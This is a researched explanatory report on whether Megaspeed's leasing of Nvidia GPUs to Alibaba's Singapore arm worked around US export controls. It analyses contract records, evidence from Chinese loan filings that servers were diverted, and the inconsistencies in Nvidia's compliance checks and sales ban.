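A more ambitious argument relies on BIS's May 2026 guidance, which covers chips that are "for" companies headquartered in China. If Megaspeed ordered a batch of servers only because Alibaba had signed a contract and paid a deposit, the servers were arguably for Alibaba, whoever owned them. AsiaOne's Reuters report gives this some support by describing the 2023 rules as meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. But the same report says that earlier rules did not fully cover overseas cloud arrangements, and BIS treated cloud access as an open question in the document that created the headquarters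 requirement. A court would probably take "for" to mean the company that receives the hardware, and a seller could at least say honestly that it had read it that way.

Selling to the same company while knowing that it will send the chips to China without a licence is plainly illegal, even if every form gives a Malaysian address. The main dispute in court would be about what the seller knew. Useful evidence would include messages about the real destination, orders far too large for the declared data centre or warnings that managers ignored. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has accused Nvidia of knowingly making such sales.

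The Information has linked Jensen Huang's rapport with Alice Huang to at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments. That figure alone does not show whether the arrangement evaded export rules, because Nvidia could legally sell some products to China for part of that time, such as the H800 until late 2023. A prosecutor would have to show which chips needed a licence when they were shipped, where they ended up and who at Nvidia knew.

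Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence is the simplest violation. The export rules apply to foreign companies too, so a Malaysian firm that sends servers containing these chips to Shanghai without a licence has illegally re-exported them. BIS could penalise the firm without proving that it knew the rule, but a criminal case would require that proof.

### Whether anyone could have seen the controls coming

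Companies often plan for likely rules, so an arrangement can be a workaround for a rule that does not exist yet. In this case, earlier restrictions had given warning. BIS had put four Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing on the Entity List in 2015, another five in 2019 and seven more in 2021. In 2019 it had also listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and a year later it largely cut Huawei off from advanced chips. By early 2022, anyone who sold chips to a large Chinese technology company knew that the US government could suddenly block those sales.

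That is different from knowing that a ban on A100s was coming, and Nvidia's public forecasts suggest that its management did not know. On August 24, 2022, two days before the government's letter arrived, Nvidia gave investors a revenue outlook that included about $400 million of potential sales to China that the new requirement might affect, Converge Digest (2022) reported. That was roughly 7 per cent of expected revenue for the quarter. The rule also threatened to stop Nvidia from finishing the H100, and the company needed special US permission to continue, Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). If Nvidia had expected the ban, it would probably have moved that work out of China beforehand.

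But forecasts show only what senior management was prepared to tell investors. A salesperson in Asia might have heard a nervous customer ask for a backup plan months earlier. Inside information might also have come through BIS's industry advisory committees, which BIS said in 2023 it had consulted about the October 2022 rule. BIS did not say when it consulted them or who took part, and nobody has reported that Nvidia's sales team learned anything that way.

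The 2022 rules left Alibaba free to buy chips for its own data centres outside China, so it did not need another company to own them until November 2023. Someone who had foreseen the actual rules in early 2022 would have had little reason to seek out a newcomer like Alice Huang. Her role makes more sense if Alibaba feared being put on the Entity List, as Huawei was, because it might then have been unable to buy chips but still able to rent them. It also makes sense if Alibaba wanted capacity without paying for the servers upfront.

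The arrangement may also have become a workaround only later. Alibaba could have agreed to rent for ordinary business reasons, then found once the controls arrived that renting was its best legal way to get H100s. In that case, the word "workaround" in The Information's 2026 headline could describe how the arrangement turned out rather than its original purpose.

### Whether "evasion" is the right word

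People who call the introductions evasion can make a decent case without claiming that Nvidia broke the law. When BIS imposed the controls, it wrote that it wanted to limit China's ability to get advanced chips or further develop AI. A company that rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia can train the same model it would have trained in Shanghai. If Nvidia's staff expected restrictions and set up a way for Alibaba to keep using the chips despite them, they helped defeat the policy before it began. The early date of the introductions is less of an excuse if Nvidia kept supplying the same business after BIS imposed the controls.

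BIS has similarly described legal conduct as a way around its rules. It announced the 2023 headquarters requirement under the heading "Circumvention Prevention", although Chinese companies had been free to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries until then. Josh Gottheimer, the other sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, likewise complained of China "renting what they can't buy".

The case that the arrangement did not evade US export rules is stronger. No controls on these sales existed when the introductions took place, and the controls that followed did not cover renting. BIS asked about cloud access in October 2023 but did not restrict it in general until three years later. In between, it warned only about weapons and military intelligence, and it abandoned the one broader rule that might have covered Megaspeed's purchases. Gottheimer and Moolenaar wrote their bill because cloud companies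 in the United States could rent the same chips to Chinese customers, and American companies were doing so openly from American data centres.

The argument from the policy's aim is also incomplete, because BIS had more than one aim. In the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". Leaving foreign data centres alone may have been a mistake, but the government made that choice more than once, and companies were entitled to rely on it.

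If the sources are right about the purpose, "workaround" is fair, though "avoidance" would be more exact. "Evasion" would fit only if records from 2022 showed that the people involved expected to break the coming rules, for instance by moving the servers to China later.

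## 2023 to 2025: Megaspeed's growth and its contracts with Alibaba

Megaspeed, which rented chips to Alibaba, was a games developer's overseas arm until Alice Huang took it over in March 2023 and became its managing director. The fullest account of its growth comes from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, which obtained hundreds of documents from Megaspeed and its affiliates, customers and suppliers. China Digital Times has a copy, *【404文库】财新｜康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026), in its archive of Chinese articles at risk of censorship.

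Several people told Caixin that Megaspeed's business from the start was to serve the Chinese demand for computing power that US export controls had pushed abroad. It is fair to call that a "workaround", but the controls had been in force for months when Alice Huang took over Megaspeed, so its plans in 2023 can't show what Alibaba or Nvidia's sales team intended in early 2022.

### Who owned Megaspeed and who ran it

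Alice Huang was Megaspeed's registered owner for about eight months. In November 2023, all the shares went to Swiftdata, a month-old Singapore company with registered capital of S$50,000. According to Caixin, Swiftdata's sole shareholder was Tan Yong Pong. Company filings summarised by Reuters in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) show that he became a director of Swiftdata on October 31 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. Alice Huang's term as managing director ended that November, and Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner on November 14.

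Three days later, BIS's licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent took effect. BIS had published the rule in October, so whoever arranged the transfer could have known about it, though the timing may be a coincidence.

People who know the company told Caixin that Tan only signed the papers. They said Kang Wei ran Megaspeed, and most of the operating staff worked in mainland China under contracts with companies he controlled. Alice Huang, they said, handled personnel and administration and dealt with Jensen Huang. One of these people said Kang Wei never signed anything, although everyone at the company knew he was the boss. Another source blamed the pair's downfall on their use of nominees, people who hold shares on someone else's behalf.

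If their account is right, Megaspeed may have had its real headquarters in China, and its chip purchases would have needed a US licence from November 17, 2023. But the sources are anonymous and spoke after a struggle for control of the company. Their account also does not establish how much Nvidia knew about where Megaspeed's managers worked.

Singapore's police also treated Alice Huang as still involved in Megaspeed after 2023. In February 2025, they began investigating the company over possible false declarations about servers. They investigated Huang as its "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police found too little evidence to charge her, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down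 her role.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also played down Alice Huang's role, telling a White House official in about August 2026 that she exaggerated her importance at Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to one person who knew about the conversation. Caixin's description of Kang Wei as the real boss gives Teter's claim some support. But Nvidia had an obvious interest in making Huang seem unimportant. She also handled the relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, so she was hardly a minor figure at a company that depended on Nvidia chips.

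Megaspeed announced on November 15, 2026 that Alice Huang had left the company in August 2025, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left The Company in August 2025* (2026). *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) gives the date as August 30 and adds that Megaspeed says she has had no role since. If she left then, she stayed at the company for 21 months after the filings stopped listing her as a director.

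Several people told Caixin that she finally lost control of the company in a fight over its seals. A Chinese company's official seal works like an authorised signature, so whoever holds it can commit the company to a contract. Kang Wei has also lost control and is in custody over a separate case.

### What the Nvidia partnership was worth

Cloud Partner status let Megaspeed offer its customers Nvidia's full range of GPUs, and Caixin calls this status the company's core commercial asset. In an early business plan, Megaspeed compared itself to CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed American company that rents out GPUs on a huge scale. Megaspeed wanted to become the CoreWeave of the Asia-Pacific region, with single networks of more than 10,000 chips.

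Megaspeed also claimed to have received half of Nvidia's Asia-Pacific allocation in the last quarter of 2023, nearly 3,000 servers, and expected at least 10,000 more in 2024. The company's accounts make it very unlikely that those servers had arrived. They would have cost about $730 million at the prices Megaspeed later paid, but in 2023 it had total assets of $33 million and no revenue. It probably had only a place in the queue, which was still worth a lot when customers with far more money couldn't get chips.

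A year later, Megaspeed had assets of $3 billion and revenue of $294 million, slightly below the $320 million in its business plan. It lost $20 million after tax. Alibaba's money probably funded much of the growth. Caixin reports that Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, paid Megaspeed just over $2 billion in advance around the start of 2024 for the use of about 5,000 servers. That is at least $400,000 a server, and Megaspeed was buying servers for about $244,000 each, so the advance could have covered the purchases without a bank loan.

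A Megaspeed document that Caixin obtained sets out how a deal was supposed to work:

1. A Chinese cloud company decides how much computing power it needs abroad and settles the type, price and number of GPUs with Nvidia.
2. It signs a lease with Megaspeed that guarantees a minimum rent.
3. Megaspeed orders the agreed quantity from Nvidia.
4. Megaspeed installs the servers in a data centre and runs them for the customer.

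In this arrangement, Nvidia would have known which Chinese company each batch was for before Megaspeed ordered it. Selling on those terms wasn't illegal in itself, but it would weaken any claim by Nvidia that it didn't know who Megaspeed's customers were. It would also strengthen the argument, based on BIS's guidance of May 2026, that the chips were "for" a company headquartered in China. However, Megaspeed had a strong incentive to advertise its closeness to Nvidia, and its largest known hardware orders went to a server maker rather than to Nvidia.

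### The contract records

Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on December 1, 2026 that she had reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in all. Reuters published a news article, carried by AsiaOne, and a list of the largest entries, carried as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). These are the main entries under Apex's name or listed with them, with the value per unit worked out from Reuters' figures:

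| Entry | Value | What it covers | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 computing modules | $3.45 million |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | $3.45 million |
| Supplementary agreement | $1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops, due by February 28, 2026 | – |
| Agreement | $445 million | 2,248 computing modules | $198,000 |
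| Indonesian project | About $340 million | 625 systems | $544,000 |
| Additional deposits | $110 million | Not given | – |
| Deposit refund | $50 million | Not given | – |
| Monthly service agreements, late 2024 | $14–16 million each | Not given | – |

Both large deposits came with amendments to an agreement that runs until March 2028.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed the biggest hardware orders with Aivres, the California server maker. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, the Chinese manufacturer on the Entity List.

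| Order | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules, July 2025 | $804 million | $3.23 million |
| Extra components for those modules | $136 million | $0.55 million |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 |
| 816 H200 servers, later 818 | About $199 million | $244,000 |

Reuters' two pieces differ on the $1.52 billion for 440 systems: the list describes it as a refundable deposit, while AsiaOne's article calls it an order. "Deposit" is probably right, because both entries come to almost exactly the same amount per unit, and it would be odd for a deposit on one batch to equal the full price of another.

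The pieces also describe the $13.3 billion total differently. The article describes it as the value of contracts for Nvidia hardware. The list describes it more carefully, as contracts, transactions and other agreements, some of which have little to do with hardware. The data-centre deals named in the list total about $1.9 billion, mostly for buildings and electricity.

### Why $13.3 billion is neither sales nor revenue

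Megaspeed may have to return a refundable deposit, so accountants treat it as a debt to the customer. It becomes revenue only if Megaspeed keeps it as payment for computing power it has supplied. The two deposits of March 2025 account for $3.64 billion, more than a quarter of the total. The monthly service agreements, for $14 million to $16 million each, are much closer to ordinary revenue.

Amendments can also inflate the total. Megaspeed increased its order of H200 servers from 816 to 818. If its records list both versions at full value, the two extra servers, worth about $500,000 together, add nearly $200 million to the total.

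The biggest problem is that the same machines can be recorded several times. For example, Megaspeed ordered the 249 GB300 modules for $804 million and bought extra parts for $136 million. If Apex's $1.1 billion agreement is for the same machines, which is likely, Megaspeed recorded about $2.04 billion for hardware worth $940 million. The lease on the building adds another entry, as do deals within the group, such as about $300 million of cloud services between the Singapore and Malaysian companies and a $44 million agreement for 200 H200 servers.

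A former employee told Caixin that many deals overlapped, that much of the paperwork was for show and that staff signed some contracts to justify payments already made. An internal approval may therefore be poor evidence of what Megaspeed and its customers had agreed, let alone what they did.

How much Apex paid is also unclear. The advance of early 2024 and the two deposits of March 2025 would come to at least $5.6 billion. Reuters had earlier reported only about $4.2 billion in advance payments from Apex, and that figure included other companies in Southeast Asia. Apex may not have paid the later deposits in full, or Megaspeed may have credited part of the first payment towards them.

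### Matching Alibaba's contracts to the hardware

Caixin lists eight batches of computing power, numbered two to nine, that Apex had ordered from Megaspeed by mid-2025. It gives their size in petaflops, while Reuters mostly counts machines. The matches below are inferred by converting petaflops into machines, which neither outlet does.

The speeds of batches two to seven are all exact multiples of 7.912 petaflops, the speed of a server with eight H100 or H200 chips. Each chip does 0.989 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Caixin gives the batches' speeds to three decimal places, and a random number of that kind has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being a multiple of 7.912, so all six could not plausibly be multiples by chance.

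The last two batches are multiples of 180. Nvidia's specifications list a GB300 NVL72 rack at 360 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chips skip half the calculations because they involve a zero. Without it, the rack does 180 petaflops. The H100 figure of 0.989 also excludes sparsity.

| Apex batch | Petaflops | Equivalent | Same number in the Reuters records |
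|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13,355.456 | 1,688 servers | None published |
| 3 | 8,608.256 | 1,088 servers | Order for 1,088 H100 servers |
| 4 | 18,688.144 | 2,362 servers | Order for 2,362 H100 servers |
| 5 | 11,361.632 | 1,436 servers | None published |
| 6 | 6,456.192 | 816 servers | Order for 816 H200 servers |
| 7 | 17,786.176 | 2,248 servers | Order for 2,248 H200 servers, and Apex's agreement for 2,248 modules |
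| 8 | 79,200 | 440 racks | Deposit for 440 systems |
| 9 | 110,700 | 615 racks | Deposit for 615 modules |

The 44,820 petaflops in Apex's supplementary agreement fit the same pattern. They equal 249 racks at 180 petaflops each, and Megaspeed ordered 249 GB300 modules.

Neither Caixin nor Reuters names the number format. Nvidia gives the same two speeds for a more precise format, TF32, with the shortcut included, so the contracts may have used that instead, which wouldn't change the number of machines. But the speeds don't show whether the machines were H100s or H200s, or whether the racks were GB300s or the older GB200s.

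The table shows that Reuters uses "computing modules" for two different units. The 615 modules covered by the deposit are racks of 72 chips each, while the 2,248 in the agreement are ordinary servers with eight chips each. Assuming that the term means the same thing in both cases would make the chip count for one of them wrong by a factor of nine.

Each of the four large orders for eight-chip servers was for exactly the same number of machines as an Apex batch. Megaspeed evidently bought what Alibaba had asked for, much as the business plan described, rather than building up a stock of servers and then looking for tenants. This is the best evidence so far for the argument that Megaspeed's purchases were "for" a Chinese company in the sense of BIS's guidance.

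Apex's deposit of $3.45 million a rack was more than the $3.23 million that Megaspeed paid for a GB300 rack, and about nine-tenths of the cost with the extra components. If the other racks cost about the same, Alibaba was paying nearly all the cost in advance for machines it would not own. It also chose the quantity and was to have the use of the racks until 2028. This was commercially similar to buying them, but the legal difference was large because BIS required a licence for a Chinese company to buy the racks but generally not to rent them.

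The matches are also some evidence against the idea that Megaspeed ordered this hardware mainly to smuggle it. If Alibaba was paying for the output of exactly 2,248 servers in Southeast Asia, it would have noticed a few hundred missing. That argument fails if Alibaba was involved in the diversion, which it denies, or if the contracts with Apex were a cover. Investigators and reporters have traced other hardware to China, but the Reuters records do not show any of these machines arriving there.

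### Whether the machines arrived

A contract that matches an order shows only that the two plans were consistent. Either side could have cancelled, the supplier could have delivered late, or the servers could have gone elsewhere. The match between Caixin's and Reuters' figures is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because both may have used the same leaked files.

The evidence of delivery is better for the 249 GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each, or 17,928 in total. At $804 million, the order cost about $44,850 a chip. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That matches 98 per cent of the order, at almost exactly the same price per chip. Because 17,544 is not a multiple of 72, some chips probably travelled separately from their racks or are missing from the records. Even so,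 the July 2025 order very likely reached Malaysia.

At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those racks alone could perform 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of the largest training runs of 2023, in six and a half days.

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Jensen Huang later told senators that it did so because Megaspeed had resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). But Megaspeed placed the GB300 order a month after the ban and imported the chips four months after that. Aivres may have filled the order with chips it already had or expected from Nvidia. In that case, the ban did not extend to the partners through which Megaspeed bought its hardware. Stanciuc noted that Megaspeed was still an official Cloud Partner in November 2026.

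Apex's two deposits were for a total of 1,055 racks. The published hardware orders cover the 249 GB300 racks, and Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary bought $22 million of parts for another 85 racks of GB200 servers in Bangkok. Even if all of these were for Apex, more than two-thirds of the 1,055 racks have no published order. Caixin describes late 2025 and early 2026 as the original delivery dates for the two batches, which suggests that at least some of the racks arrived late or never arrived.

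In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an $897 million agreement with YTL DC South in Malaysia for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity over seven years. In August it recorded a proposed deal with Computility Technology for another 100 megawatts. The combined capacity is consistent with the order for 1,055 GB300 racks, which would need about 150 megawatts before cooling, at roughly 140 kilowatts each.

The contracts show how much Megaspeed was risking. The YTL agreement required a $300 million bank guarantee and would have outlasted the Apex agreement by about four years. If Alibaba had left in 2028, Megaspeed would have been paying for a very large building without its main tenant. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped the company, according to Bloomberg.

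### Users, licences and the companies' replies

The records do not identify who used the computing power. Apex was the customer on paper, but the users could have been Alibaba's own researchers or any of its cloud customers. The records also do not show whether anyone in China logged in to the machines, though it would be surprising if nobody did, since Megaspeed's whole business was to serve Chinese demand from abroad.

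The users' identity also matters legally, because even before November 2026 BIS could require a licence if a company knew that the chips would train models for military intelligence. In *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the New York Times has traced how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba and reported that Alibaba co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called this "groundless". Alibaba's role in founding the laboratory does not show that the laboratory used Megaspeed's machines or that anyone trained a military model on them.

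Reuters also could not determine whether the companies obtained any US licences they needed. For most of the orders, whether they needed a licence depends on where Megaspeed really had its headquarters. If it counted as Chinese because Kang Wei ran it from the mainland, every H100, H200 and GB300 it bought in 2024 and 2025 needed a licence. Otherwise, the servers bound for Malaysia generally did not.

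Nvidia told Reuters that it was cooperating with congressional investigations and had responded to Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed. It said it complied with export controls by following the government's sanctions lists and lists of prohibited users. Checking those lists would not have identified Megaspeed before November 23, 2026, when it was added to the Entity List. Since 2023, sellers have also had to find out where an unlisted customer's parent company is. Nvidia did not explain in its statement what it did to check this for Megaspeed.

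Nvidia added that it was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it. Inspur had been on the Entity List since 2023, so Nvidia could have asked about Aivres's ownership well before Megaspeed's $804 million order. Neither Aivres nor Inspur answered Reuters' questions.

Megaspeed did not comment on the records. In its statement two weeks earlier, it said that its business was lawful, that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations and that it had hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports. Those lawyers would have access to delivery receipts, server logs and the bank entries for Apex's deposits, which could show how much of the $13.3 billion went into working machines and who used them.

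## 2024 to 2026: the search for chips diverted to China

US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years before its contract records became public. On November 17, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments described their work in a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). Agencies rarely discuss open cases, and the departments wrote that they were doing so in the public interest and to correct inaccurate reporting. They gave this sequence:

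- In 2024, Commerce officials who were watching for chip diversion noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into Megaspeed.
- In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are with the declared user. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
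- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not explain what the suspicious activity was or what the agents found, and they did not allege that any particular chip had reached China.

Nvidia already knew of the government's interest by late 2024. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had asked for records related to Megaspeed at that time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He did not identify the authority. Between that request and the sales ban, Megaspeed recorded Apex's deposits for 1,055 racks.

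### How the case moved to the Justice Department

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less orderly account that the New York Times had published a week before the joint statement. In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to procedure, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought Teter's contact had breached procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

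The two accounts are compatible. The departments left out the emails, and the newspaper's sources did not establish that the emails caused the pause. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to pause its own investigation once a case becomes criminal, so that two teams don't interview the same witnesses.

Teter gave Congress his account on December 2, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he had learned from an email that Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer had met to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share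 information about an ongoing investigation.

Lawmakers asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang, and he answered that one "must consider the possibility". The committee's Republican majority chose which answers to publicise, but Teter was under oath and had little to gain from casting doubt on his chief executive. Teter said that Nvidia asked about the investigation and learned almost nothing.

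### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations about servers began three months before BIS asked Nvidia for its sales records. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the government has stressed that the investigation had nothing to do with espionage. Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls, but lying to a supplier about where goods are going can be an offence under its own laws.

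The police gave Alice Huang a warning instead of charging her, and Singapore barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

In late November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's inquiry was separate from the American one and that the chips had only passed through Singapore on their way to other countries. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported that he also said Singapore was seeking more information from the US. Singapore's police can examine the paperwork signed there, but they can't easily find out what happened to a server in Malaysia. Their decision not to charge Alice Huang is therefore little evidence of whether chips reached China.

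### Serial numbers in Chinese loan documents

The best public evidence that restricted chips reached China comes from loan documents. A Chinese company that pledges equipment as collateral can register the pledge with the central bank, which warns other lenders that the equipment is already subject to a claim. The filings often list serial numbers so that the lender can identify the machines it may seize if the borrower defaults.

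Four New York Times reporters went through hundreds of pages of these filings for an investigation that The Straits Times published as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The filings describe the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" and do not name Nvidia. The reporters identified the processors by comparing the serial numbers with records on the websites of the server makers Super Micro, of Silicon Valley, and Gigabyte, of Taiwan. They traced nearly 400 servers to three companies connected to Alice Huang and her family, in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most of the servers contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Blackwell chips.

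The H100 and H200 servers went to two data-centre operators, Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. Kang Wei chaired Wuhu Century Longteng until 2024. The company's name matches the computing park in Wuhu that Century Longteng, the developer linked to Kang and Alice Huang, agreed to build in 2022.

Chinese companies have these chips inside China, so remote access does not explain them. The US has never authorised Blackwell sales to China, and it required a licence for the H100 before Nvidia had begun shipping it in volume. President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales only in December 2025, and many of the filings predate that. Unless BIS granted licences that nobody has mentioned, someone diverted most of these servers.

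A filing shows only that a company pledged a machine, which the lender may never have inspected. A dishonest borrower could list servers it did not have, although it would need the serial numbers of hundreds of real ones.

More importantly, the filings don't show how the servers got to China. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. Both statements could be true, because servers often pass through several middlemen. Megaspeed's largest known orders went to a different manufacturer, Aivres, so the New York Times's findings alone don't show that Megaspeed ever owned these servers.

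At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai, according to *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026). Bloomberg had published two investigations by then. The first presented evidence that several Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang had smuggled Nvidia chips, according to *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026). The second concerned restricted chips at a Chinese data centre linked to her. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack there to Gigabyte. This is a small sample, but the rack holds 72 of the chips that the US government most wants to keep out of China.

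Reuters found 128 servers listed in a Chinese central-bank registry, the same kind of record the New York Times used. The two counts may overlap, so adding them could count some machines twice.

### What the $7.5 billion counts

The Information's figure of at least $7.5 billion is far larger than any amount in the loan documents. The article's headline describes the figure as chip sales to China, but its summary says only that the rapport between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang facilitated shipments of that value. The summary does not break the total down by chip, buyer or location, or explain how the reporters reached it.

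Megaspeed alone can't account for the $7.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that the company has acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. If the $7.5 billion includes all of that, at least $2.7 billion went to other companies. Shanghai Century Litong is an obvious candidate, since DIGITIMES' summary of the article gave it the key role.

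The chip counts below are estimates, except for the leasing deal Reuters reported, the single rack and Megaspeed's purchases. The last row assumes the average price Megaspeed paid.

| What someone counted | Size | Approximate number of chips | Where the chips were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that the New York Times traced | Nearly 400 servers | 3,200 to 5,000 | China |
| Leasing deal that Reuters found | 128 servers | 1,024 | China |
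| Rack that Bloomberg traced | 1 rack | 72 | China |
| Megaspeed's reported purchases | $4.6–4.8 billion | More than 136,000 | Mostly declared for Southeast Asia |
| The Information's total | At least $7.5 billion | 215,000 | No breakdown |

The first row gives a range because the 28 Blackwell machines could be ordinary eight-chip servers, with 224 chips in total, or racks, with about 2,000.

Four hundred H100 or H200 servers would cost about $98 million at the roughly $244,000 that Megaspeed paid for each, or 1.3 per cent of The Information's $7.5 billion total. The actual amount diverted could be much larger, because a company that paid cash for smuggled servers would have no reason to register them as collateral. But much of the $7.5 billion is probably hardware that stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use remotely, and some may be chips that Nvidia could legally sell to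 China at the time, so the total is not a measure of the value of chips smuggled into China.

### Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. He said some of the equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation. In written testimony quoted by IANS, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

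In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Bloomberg's later reporting, which Stanciuc summarises, undermines that assurance. According to that reporting, Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. If Megaspeed bought about 136,000 chips, Nvidia had overlooked more than a third of them. In December 2025, the company said it had checked additional warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found.

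Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. There may be an innocent explanation, such as Megaspeed renting the space under another company's name, but Nvidia declined to give one.

Nvidia's tolerance for missing chips is unclear too. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are fewer than one rack holds, and a clerk could easily miscount by that many in an inventory of tens of thousands. But a smuggler who knew the tolerance could stay within it and still take chips worth more than $2 million at the price Megaspeed paid.

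In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), the chairmen of the two House committees that questioned Teter said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems. Both want stronger export controls, so they were not neutral, but the miscount gives them good reason to ask.

### When and why Nvidia stopped selling

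Accounts differ on the date of the sales ban. The joint statement and an Nvidia spokesman put it in June 2025. According to the committee's summary of his interview, Teter ordered the block in October 2025. Nvidia may have stopped its own sales in June and extended the block to subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix later, but none of the accounts describes two steps.

In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that the government had said no. If Nvidia had already banned Megaspeed by then, this was an odd thing to say, unless it wanted to stress that the government had not ordered the ban.

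If the June date is right, Nvidia's top lawyer was asking officials about the investigation that summer on behalf of a customer Nvidia had already dropped. If October is right, Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a customer for months after investigators had asked for its sales records, and Megaspeed placed its $804 million order for GB300 racks before the ban. Either way, the chips arrived in Malaysia after the ban. Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the manufacturers that build servers with its chips about its sales block, which may explain how the chips got there.

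The stated reason for the ban has also changed. In about August 2026, Teter told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. Jensen Huang later told senators that Teter halted shipments because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's team inspect some of the boxes. Both reasons could be true, but only the concern about inspections suggests that Nvidia suspected diversion.

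Jensen Huang and Teter also contradict each other on when Jensen Huang learned of the block. Teter testified that he told Jensen Huang "right away" and that "he accepted it", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). A day earlier, Jensen Huang had told the committees' leaders that he learned of it "quite a bit later". An email or meeting record from 2025 could show which account is correct.

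### Megaspeed's answer

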